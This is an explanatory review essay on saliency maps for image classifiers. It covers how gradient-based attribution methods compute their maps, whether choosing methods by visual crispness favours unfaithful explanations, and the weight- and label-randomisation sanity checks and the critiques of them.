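# Visual crispness and faithfulness in saliency maps and other interpretability methods

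## What is a saliency map, and what makes one faithful?

A saliency map is an image that scores each pixel of an input by its importance to a neural network's output. There are many ways to compute these maps, and researchers have often chosen among them by how clean or sharp the maps look. The questions are whether this habit favours methods that inaccurately show what the network relied on, and when cleaning up a map makes it more accurate.

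Most of the networks that saliency maps explain are image classifiers. A classifier receives a colour photograph $x$ as a list of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. It multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this over many layers. The usual function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network finally produces a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ that it can recognise, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. Many networks then turn the scores into probabilities, but saliency maps usually explain the raw score, since a probability can rise only because the scores of other classes fall.

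An attribution method takes a network, an image and a class, and computes an importance score for each pixel. "Importance" has several exact definitions, and the basic methods differ mainly in which one they use.

### How the basic methods compute a map

The oldest of these methods for deep image classifiers comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^{T}x + b$, where the size of a pixel's weight tells how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear. Close to one particular image, though, a linear function approximates it (this is the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score. The plain gradient map is the collection of those derivatives:

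$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Each entry in the gradient is the rate at which the class score would change with a small change in that pixel's value. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, yields all the entries. Since a colour pixel has three entries, one per colour channel, Simonyan and colleagues took their absolute values and kept the largest. Taking absolute values meant that even this first map did not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

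Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel itself:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A gradient map and a gradient-times-input map can rank the same pixels differently. Take an image of three pixels, $x = (0, 3, 5)$, and a model $f = w \cdot x$ with $w = (2, -1, 0)$. The output is $-3$, the gradient is $(2, -1, 0)$, and gradient times input is $(0, -3, 0)$. The first pixel, which is black, is the most important in the gradient map because brightening it would change the output fastest. It has no importance in the other map because its value is 0, so it added nothing to this output. The third pixel is the brightest, but it correctly scores zero in both maps because its weight is 0, so it has no effect on the output.

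Both maps are correct, but they measure different things. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference with an investment example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose that capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the amount invested in fund A plus 10 times the amount invested in fund B, and that an investor has put 100,000 dollars into A and 1,000 into B. The investor needs the gradient, $(1.05, 10)$, to decide where to put the next dollar. Gradient times input, $(105{,}000,\ 10{,}000)$, shows how much of the final capital came from each fund. It ranks fund A first, the reverse of the gradient's order.

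Multiplying the gradient by the input was originally proposed to make maps sharper, as Ancona and colleagues note. Some of that sharpness may come from the photograph itself. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a black-and-white edge in the input can create an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. They also described the opposite failure, where black has the value 0 and the map never highlights a black ball on a white background, even though the classifier correctly recognises it.

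The plain gradient has a blind spot of its own. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the only input there is gets no credit for an output that it plainly produced. Multiplying by the input does not help, since twice nothing is nothing. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, picks a reference image $x'$ called the baseline (often a black one), moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image, and adds up the gradients met on the way:

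$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 along half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the other half. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, a property called completeness. For the three-pixel model with an all-black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the same $(0, -3, 0)$ as gradient times input.

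The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider the model $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, each input gets half the attribution. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, the second input gets all of it, because only that input differs from the baseline, even though the model and the prediction are the same. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions of this sort, and that a map means little unless they are stated.

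SmoothGrad, the method that gave Smilkov and colleagues their title, addresses the specks that cover most plain gradient maps. It makes $n$ copies of the image, adds a different dose of random noise to each, computes a map for every copy and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad averages gradients because a network's derivatives can vary sharply between images that look identical to a person, so a local average may be more informative than the value at one point. For the three-pixel model, SmoothGrad always returns $(2, -1, 0)$ because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere; averaging has an effect only where the network's response is nonlinear. The user chooses both $n$ and $\sigma$, and each pair of values defines a variant of the method that can produce a different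 map for the same network and photograph.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes its map at the network's last convolutional layer rather than at the pixels. The output of this layer is a stack of small grids, each showing where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the gradient of the class score, averaged over all positions in that grid. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to cover the image. In the networks used in the paper, each grid is only 14 by 14, so the enlarged map is a soft blob that can show where a cat is but cannot pick out its stripes.

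### Faithfulness and plausibility

A user who has several saliency maps for one prediction needs a standard for choosing between them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two standards that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which for a saliency map depends on how well it matches what a person expects to see highlighted. They were writing about language models, but their definitions don't depend on language.

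A map can be plausible without being faithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compared the output of an edge detector on photographs with the maps produced by well-known attribution methods. An edge detector marks abrupt changes in brightness without using the classifier, so its images contain no information about how the classifier works. Yet they looked strikingly similar to the maps from some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, and highlighted features that a viewer could easily mistake for the reasons for the classification.

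A map that highlights unexpected features may still be faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, where a person might have expected stethoscopes or uniforms. The classifier mislabelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, and in the training pictures 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. These results support the maps with evidence from the model's behaviour rather than from how the maps look. The evidence is circumstantial, since nobody looked inside the network to confirm what it used.

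An odd map is very hard to interpret without evidence of that kind. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, has an example in which a network labels a photograph of a dog beside a book as "greyhound", and Grad-CAM highlights only the book. The map may be wrong, or the network may really have responded to something around the book. We can't tell which from the picture, and there is no ground truth to check the map against.

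This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of the measurement of faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject improved user performance as a measure. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to work on the model itself, for instance by removing the pixels that a map ranks highest and observing how the output changes.

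Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the model it explains, so it loses something. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to keep finding counterexamples that show methods are not perfectly faithful. They would rather know whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. Saliency maps are also limited because they have one number per pixel, while networks respond to pixels in combination. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared, including Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of pixels unless the model behaves linearly. A map may be a good guide to the effects of single pixels but a poor guide to those of large groups, so a claim that it is faithful needs to specify the question it is supposed to answer.

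### What "crisp" means

Crispness differs from plausibility, since a sharp outline of the wrong object is crisp but implausible. The word covers at least three properties that a viewer takes in together: sparsity (few bright pixels), fine edges, and a lack of scattered specks.

Sparsity has a well-established measure, the Gini index, which economists use for the inequality of wealth. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, checked fifteen measures against six properties that a measure of sparsity ought to have, and only the Gini index had all six. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, applied it to the absolute values of attribution scores. Sort the $N$ absolute scores from smallest to largest, write $v_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th of them and $\lVert v \rVert_1$ for their sum, and the index is

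$$G(v) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{v_{(k)}}{\lVert v \rVert_1}\left(\frac{N - k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N}\right)$$

A map of four pixels scores 0 if all four are equal and 0.75 if one pixel holds all the value. The maximum score approaches 1 as the number of pixels grows. In the three-pixel model, the gradient scores 0.44 and gradient times input scores 0.67. Both maps are exact, so the second is sparser but no more accurate.

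The Gini index doesn't measure how scattered the bright pixels are, because it sorts pixel values without regard to position. Sixteen equally bright pixels on an otherwise dark grid of 256 score 0.94 whether they form a square or are spread across the grid.

High-frequency power is the natural measure of fine detail. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites the map as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad blobs, and high-frequency waves carry thin lines and abrupt jumps. The measure is the share of the total squared amplitude above some cutoff frequency. The cutoff has to be chosen, but a more serious weakness is that isolated specks are also abrupt jumps, so a clean outline and scattered noise can both score high. Distinguishing them requires a separate count, such as the number of disconnected islands left after discarding all pixels below some brightness.

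Blurring shows how far the three can come apart. Take one row of a map, with a solid patch and a stray speck:

0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0

Replace each value by the average of itself and its two neighbours (counting anything beyond the ends as 0), and the row becomes:

0, 0, 3, 6, 9, 6, 3, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0

The speck has fallen from a third of the patch's height to a ninth, so the row looks cleaner. The row also looks less sharp because the patch has lost its edges. The sum of squared differences between neighbouring values, a rough proxy for high-frequency power, falls from 180 to 56. The Gini index drops from 0.72 to 0.60 because the brightness has spread. With signed scores, the Gini index can rise instead, since blurring can cancel neighbouring positive and negative specks and leave only the patch.

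So "crisp maps are less faithful" is several hypotheses, and a method could support one and refute another. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, give an early sign that the distinction matters in practice. They deleted growing shares of a classifier's smallest weights, retrained it each time, and measured the maps' sparsity with the Gini index and their faithfulness with a removal test. Integrated Gradients maps were sparser than plain gradient maps at every stage. They were sparsest with about 20% of the weights deleted, when their faithfulness had hardly changed. Their faithfulness scores were best at 50% to 70%, where background noise had begun to return. Each stage is a different network, so the comparison mixes changes in the maps with changes in the network they describe. It also covers only one architecture and ten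 image classes.

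## How does appearance influence which methods are used?

Most attribution methods have settings, which researchers have often chosen by looking at the resulting maps. SmoothGrad is a good case to study because Smilkov and colleagues described how they chose its noise level and sample count, and other researchers still use their values.

### How SmoothGrad got its settings

Smilkov and colleagues wrote that there was no ground truth for scoring saliency maps, so they judged the maps by eye, citing five earlier papers as precedent. They looked for "visual coherence", meaning that the highlights fell on the object and not the background. They also checked whether a map for "monkey" concentrated on the monkey when the picture also contained a spoon. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided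 Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave the sharpest maps but was prone to failure, especially on images with a uniform background.

They set the noise level in the same way. They compared maps of five gazelle photographs at increasing levels of noise and found that a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values seemed to balance sharpness against the structure of the original image. They warned that the ideal level varied from image to image. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 noisy copies.

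Structure preservation and visual coherence can both be judged without reference to the classifier. An edge detector preserves the structure of a photograph very well, and a map that correctly shows a classifier relying on the background fails on visual coherence. The model and the explanation can each be sound or faulty, which gives four cases. According to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a viewer who judges by plausibility reaches the right verdict in only one of them.

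Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell in advance whether the specks they removed reflected "an underlying truth about how networks perform classification". Scattered pixels may have been central to the decision. Derivatives vary sharply between near-identical images, which gave them a reason to average the gradient over some neighbourhood. This variation doesn't determine how large the neighbourhood should be, so they chose the size by looking at the resulting maps.

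Later papers reused SmoothGrad's recommended settings. *NoiseGrad* (2021) stays within the recommended noise range, but chose 20% because that level usually gave the best scores for attribution quality. *AdaptGrad* (2024) follows the 2017 paper in running SmoothGrad with 20% noise and 50 samples, but criticises the rule for setting the noise level because it pushes pixels to values that no image can have. In an image that spans the full range from black to white, 20% noise pushes about 1% of the samples for a mid-grey pixel out of range, but half of the samples for a black one.

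Appearance was still an explicit reason for smoothing in 2025. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) mapped which regions of which training images had influenced a prediction. They used SmoothGrad, with 10% noise and 50 samples, to make the heatmaps "more visually appealing". They also tested their method without relying on appearance, by masking parts of the training images and retraining the network.

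### How much room the settings leave

Besides the noise level and sample count, a SmoothGrad user chooses whether to take absolute values and whether to multiply by the input. With three noise levels and three sample counts, these choices give 36 variants, and setting a threshold below which the map shows nothing adds more. Users must also choose a baseline for Integrated Gradients and a layer for Grad-CAM. Earlier layers usually have finer grids, so the choice of layer directly affects how detailed the map looks. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on Grad-CAM and its relatives and warned that higher resolution can amplify noise.

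Sarpong and Commey group the decisions behind attribution methods under five headings:

- what it means for a pixel to be absent;
- what reference the method compares the image with;
- which path it takes between the two;
- which altered images count as close to the original;
- what quantity the method passes back through the network.

Users get little help with such decisions. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) points out that no single metric captures the overall quality of an explanation. An automatic search therefore has no measure of overall quality to optimise, but a person can still look at the candidates and pick one.

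*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) measured how much the settings affect the maps. It tested seven methods on 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, using four classifiers that all labelled every photograph correctly. Two were ordinary networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two had the same architectures but were trained to be robust, meaning that small, deliberately misleading changes to an image rarely altered their answers. The researchers changed one setting at a time and compared the new map with a reference map.

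Changing SmoothGrad's noise level from 20% to 10% or 30% produced large differences in the maps of the ordinary networks. Two of those three levels lie within the range recommended in 2017, so users who follow that recommendation can still get very different maps. Raising the sample count from 50 to 800 gave maps that looked stable, but the values of individual pixels kept changing.

Occlusion has a similar problem. This method slides a blank patch over the image and records how far the class probability falls at each position. When Bansal and colleagues tried it on a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, patches up to 29 pixels wide gave an empty map because the classifier could still recognize the ball from the part left visible. With a ball 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. A user who adjusts the patch size until the highlight fits the object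 will therefore get a plausible map, but not necessarily the most informative one.

They then measured how the settings affected three scores: localisation, deletion and insertion. Localisation is how well the map picks out the main object. Deletion and insertion are removal tests that track the class probability as pixels change. Deletion blanks out the highest-ranked pixels first, and insertion adds them first to an empty image. Localisation varied much more than the other two. Changing the occlusion patch by a single pixel left the maps almost identical, yet for the ordinary networks the localisation score varied by about 10% of its mean. Localisation measures agreement with a human outline of the object, so the score that the settings affected most was a measure of plausibility. Averages over the whole dataset, which papers usually report, concealed much of the variation in individual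 maps.

LIME hides random combinations of image segments and fits a simple model to the results. It gave different maps when only the random seed changed, but changing the number of segments moved its average insertion score about 130 times as much as changing the seed did.

The study also found that cleaning up maps can make different models look alike. Increasing the sample count made SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet up to 1.4 times as similar to the robust one's plain gradient maps. Guided Backpropagation raised the average similarity from 0.239 to 0.377, on a scale where identical images score 1. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a user could mistake one classifier's reasoning for another's. Part of the increase may come from smoothness alone, since the robust network's gradients are already smooth and two smooth maps of the same photograph tend to resemble each other. Users could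 still be misled, because they can't tell from the maps why they look alike.

### How researchers and users check their methods

*SAM* shows that people have many options, but not how they choose among them. The best evidence on how they choose comes from counts of how papers evaluate their methods, though these counts cover all of explainable AI, not only saliency maps.

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable, though this share fell over the period. Another 58% used some quantitative evaluation, and 22% ran a user study. However, quantitative evaluation does not necessarily test faithfulness. One of the two properties that papers measured most often was coherence,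 which includes plausibility, or agreement with what people already know about the subject, such as where the object is.

More recent papers do somewhat better, at least by their own claims. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 56% were classified as claiming to test faithfulness and 11% as claiming a user study. Among 79 papers from CVPR 2025, a computer-vision conference, the figures were 62% and 19%. The language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of 25 sample questions, and it recorded only whether a paper claimed to run a test, not how good the test was. Even by this measure, more than a third of the papers in each group did not claim to test faithfulness.

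Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, give a much lower figure for user studies, 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7%). They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "user evaluation", so they missed studies mentioned only in a paper's main text, which probably explains much of the gap. More user studies would not settle whether explanations are faithful. Nauta and colleagues cite Ancona and colleagues' argument that such studies favour simple explanations close to what users expect over methods that may follow the network more closely.

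Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 researchers and practitioners why they had chosen their explanation method. Ease of use or good documentation was a reason for 53%, popularity for 47%, and rigorous research for only 29%. Appearance was not among the answers listed, so the survey can't measure its influence. The answers do suggest how an early choice based on appearance could spread: the method becomes popular, somebody packages it with default settings, and later users adopt both because they are readily available. To check correctness, 44% compared explanations with expert knowledge and 35% used a quantitative metric. Another 15% had not checked, but assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations.

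Two methods from 2026 show the more careful side of current practice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports scores for six values of its main parameter, with stable results in the middle of the range, although it also presents the suppression of background clutter in its maps as an advantage. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) replaces the default blur of a competing method because the default did worse on every metric reported. One version of its own method also sets the noise level for each image by searching for the largest amount of noise at which the average class score stays at 95% or more of its original value. The same rule could have set SmoothGrad's noise level without anyone judging the maps by eye.

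Researchers also have some freedom in choosing the settings of evaluation metrics, which can affect the result and are the subject of *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024). *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies explanations that describe what would have to change for a model to decide differently. Selective reporting did not necessarily lower the quality scores of these explanations, and could even raise them. The experiments did not cover saliency maps, but these also leave room for selective reporting, since many settings are defensible and papers don't always disclose them.

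### What choosing by crispness costs

A simple model shows what happens to faithfulness when people choose by appearance. Suppose a researcher tries $n$ variants, each with a crispness $C$ and a faithfulness $F$. Put both on a standard scale, so that the average variant scores 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, then

$$F = \rho\, C + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; Z$$

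where $Z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $C$. It stands for everything about faithfulness that crispness can't predict. The researcher keeps the crispest variant. This choice depends only on $C$, so $Z$ still averages zero for the winner, and the expected faithfulness is

$$E[F_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho \cdot m_n, \qquad m_n = E[\max(C_1, \dots, C_n)]$$

For ten independent variants, $m_n$ is about 1.54. The table gives the expected faithfulness of the chosen variant in standard deviations from the average.

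| Variants tried | Crispest, $\rho = -0.3$ | Crispest, $\rho = 0$ | Crispest, $\rho = 0.3$ | Most faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.17 | 0 | +0.17 | +0.56 |
| 10 | −0.46 | 0 | +0.46 | +1.54 |
| 100 | −0.75 | 0 | +0.75 | +2.51 |

If crispness and faithfulness are negatively correlated, someone who picks the crispest-looking map from a hundred variants will, on average, end up with a less faithful one than someone who picks from two.

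If crispness and faithfulness have zero correlation, the crispest of the ten variants is on average only as faithful as one picked at random. Choosing the most faithful variant would have gained the researcher 1.54 standard deviations of faithfulness. The crispest variant has a one in ten chance of being the most faithful and an even chance of being less faithful than average, yet it looks like the best of the ten. Even with a correlation of 0.3, choosing by crispness achieves only 30% of the available gain.

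The same reasoning applies to imperfect tests of faithfulness. If a test's scores have correlation $r$ with true faithfulness, choosing by the test gives $r \cdot m_n$. Even a weak test is therefore worth using if its scores correlate with faithfulness more strongly than crispness does.

So far the model covers one round of selection, but methods go through several. Suppose the winner becomes the standard method, and the next researcher tries ten new variants scattered around it in the same way. The expected changes add up, so two rounds at $\rho = -0.3$ give an expected loss of 0.92. This selection pressure exists even if nobody intends to favour misleading maps.

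The exact numbers depend on assumptions that real methods won't fully meet. SmoothGrad maps at 10% and 12% noise are nearly the same, so ten neighbouring settings amount to fewer than ten independent variants. The relationship between crispness and faithfulness also may not be linear, since a little averaging could improve both while too much could erase real detail. Each of the three properties that make up crispness may have its own correlation with faithfulness, and these correlations have to come from experiments rather than the model.

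### The case for choosing a legible map

One explanation for judging saliency maps by appearance is that early researchers had few other ways to evaluate them. Of the main tests that Moshkovitz and colleagues list, the one that scrambles the model's weights dates from 2018, and the one that retrains the model after removing pixels dates from 2019. Perturbation tests were available by 2016, however, so some testing was possible even without ground truth. Still, Smilkov and colleagues were open about the fact that their judgements were visual, and they called for better metrics. Looking at maps is also a good way to catch obvious failures, such as an empty map.

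Legibility also has value of its own, because a reader learns nothing from a perfectly faithful map that looks like static. To include this in the selection model, let a map's value to its reader be $F + \lambda C$, where $\lambda$ is the amount of faithfulness the reader would give up for one unit of crispness. Keeping the crispest variant then gives an average value of $(\rho + \lambda)\,m_n$, and keeping the most faithful one gives $(1 + \rho\lambda)\,m_n$. The difference is $(\lambda - 1)(1 - \rho)\,m_n$, so for any correlation below 1, choosing by crispness is better only if $\lambda > 1$, meaning the reader values a unit of crispness more than a unit of faithfulness.

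That could be reasonable for an illustration in a lecture, but it is hard to defend for someone checking whether a classifier relies on the wrong evidence. Even the sum $F + \lambda C$ overvalues crispness in that case, because it counts crispness as a benefit at every level of faithfulness, and a clear map of the wrong pixels may mislead its reader more than a blurry one would.

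## Do sharp maps change when the model is randomised?

If a saliency map shows what a classifier relied on, it should change when the classifier loses what it has learned. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea. One scrambles the network's weights, and the other trains a network on scrambled labels. Both tests use the same method to produce maps of the same image from the normal and altered networks, then compare them.

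### Scrambling the weights

The tester computes maps for a trained network, then replaces the weights of the top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers and computes the maps again. The tester repeats this for each lower layer in turn until no learned weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact, to see how much each map depended on each layer. The two procedures gave similar results.

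They tested Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and scrambled it in 17 steps. They also tested a small convolutional network and a plain fully connected one, training each on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

They scored the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two use Spearman's rank correlation, once with signed scores and once with absolute values. It ranks each map's pixels by importance and measures how well the two rankings agree. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The fourth compares histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each part of a picture. All four scores averaged within 0.002 of zero between a gradient map and random noise, so a high score is a sign of real resemblance.

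Randomising the model's weights changed plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps. Even when every weight was random, it hardly changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. The maps from these two methods are among the sharpest of any. For one network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually the same picture with trained weights as with random ones, so a doctor could learn nothing from the picture about how the trained network made its estimate.

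On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores were as high as those of the two methods that failed, so the conclusion that it passed depends on the other measures and on how the maps looked.

In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, a bird's outline remained visible after several steps of randomisation, and SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values all stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as randomisation began, so the pattern of evidence for and against the class had completely changed. SmoothGrad passed the test, although the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that its map of the bird ended up resembling the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

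### Scrambling the labels

The label test uses a second trained network instead of one with random weights, which has learned nothing and so is an odd thing to explain. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained the network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of those images. It could do this only by memorising the images, and on new ones it did no better than chance. If a method gives the same map for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the map can't be showing how the images relate to their labels.

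Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on the small networks. Plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but most of the digit still had positive scores. In Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps, many signs flipped, but the digit stayed easy to see. The researchers warned that an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate explanations, even though they came from a network that had memorised random labels.

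Some maps resemble an edge detector's output, which fits these results. The resemblance, measured by SSIM, was strongest for Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which also barely responded to scrambled weights. When the researchers erased everything from a photograph except its edges, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same. This agrees with a theoretical result they cite, that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

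### Signs and black pixels

The first objection was to an early workshop version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). It measured similarity by rank correlation and concluded that trained and random networks gave similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018) that the analysis got this result for their method because it took absolute values and counted black pixels.

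Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each of them a score of exactly zero, whatever the network. Two maps of the same digit therefore share a large block of zeros, which all tie for last place. If the maps have a fraction $k$ of their pixels in common as zeros, and their remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the expected rank correlation is approximately

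$$\rho = \frac{3k}{3k + (1-k)^2}$$

The calculated correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero in both maps and 0.98 when 80% are. Two unrelated networks would therefore produce maps with a correlation near 1.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 digits using only the pixels that were not black. The correlation of absolute values dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomised, and it stayed there because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input. Two maps made by multiplying the same digit by random numbers have an average correlation of 0.42. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, likewise found that this multiplication carries the structure of the input into the map regardless of the weights. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero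 even with the black pixels included.

The full paper reported signed and unsigned correlations side by side, which answers the objection to the numbers. Its point about appearance still stands, because many saliency maps show absolute values, which hide the flipped signs. Sundararajan and Taly accepted that people look at the pictures and not the numbers, and recommended showing positive and negative scores separately. They also noted that the total of the Integrated Gradients scores, which depends on the network's output, shrank towards zero as the network's weights were randomised, and that stretching every map to full brightness hides this. So Integrated Gradients fails the test only when its scores are displayed in the usual way.

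### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised a different problem, which is that even a perfectly faithful method can produce similar maps for a trained network and a random one. On MNIST, a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a random network may also respond to the digit because the image contains nothing else. ImageNet photographs, which often have one centred object, may cause the same problem.

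In causal terms, the task is a confounder: it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the testers use. Yona and Greenfeld's correction is to average over tasks. Write $S(x; M_t)$ for the map from a network trained on task $t$ and $S(x; M')$ for the map from a random network. The effect of training on the map for image $x$ is then

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

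The original test covers only one natural task. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones, in which a trained network should attend to something that a random network would not be expected to single out. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained two networks, one to name the digit and one to recognise the added shape. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well in these examples. Both highlighted the relevant object and produced maps that differed clearly from those of a random network.

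This shows that Guided Backpropagation maps can depend on what a network has learned. But the evidence consists of example maps, and the artificial tasks involve only identifying which of two separate objects mattered, or whether half of a digit was missing. They don't test whether the method can show which features of a single object the network used, which is what a doctor would want to know about an X-ray. The task also can't fully explain the original results, because plain gradient maps changed on the same images and networks where Guided Backpropagation maps did not.

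### Noise and the order of scrambling

Noise is another possible explanation for that difference. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) began with a contradiction between two kinds of test. On three ImageNet networks, they replaced the 30 regions that each map ranked highest with blurred patches, one after another, and recorded the class probability, averaging the results over 1,000 images. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, as did several versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units of each layer on the way back to the pixels. Yet Guided Backpropagation does worse than all three gradient methods when the weights are scrambled.

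They traced part of the contradiction to SSIM. For two patches $A$ and $B$, it multiplies a comparison of their average brightness by a comparison of their patterns, which is

$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)}{c + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has zero covariance, which makes this fraction, and with it the whole product, very small. A method that returned random noise would therefore get an excellent score, since its maps would differ completely after scrambling.

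Rank correlation and ordinary correlation have the same weakness. Suppose a method draws the edges of the photograph, with a variance of 1, and adds fresh noise to each map, with a variance of 4. The edges are the same for every network, so without the noise the ordinary correlation between the maps from the trained and randomised networks would be 1. With the noise it is $1/(1+4) = 0.2$, so the method seems to pass the test even though its maps contain nothing about the network.

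The sharpest maps in the original experiments changed least, but a map with little noise will score as more similar after randomisation than a noisy one, even if both are equally faithful. The test therefore can't show whether a sharp map changed little because it is unfaithful or because it has little noise. Binder and colleagues also warn that tuning a method's settings to do well on the test may select noisier maps. This bias would be the opposite of the one created by choosing maps by appearance, which favours sharper ones.

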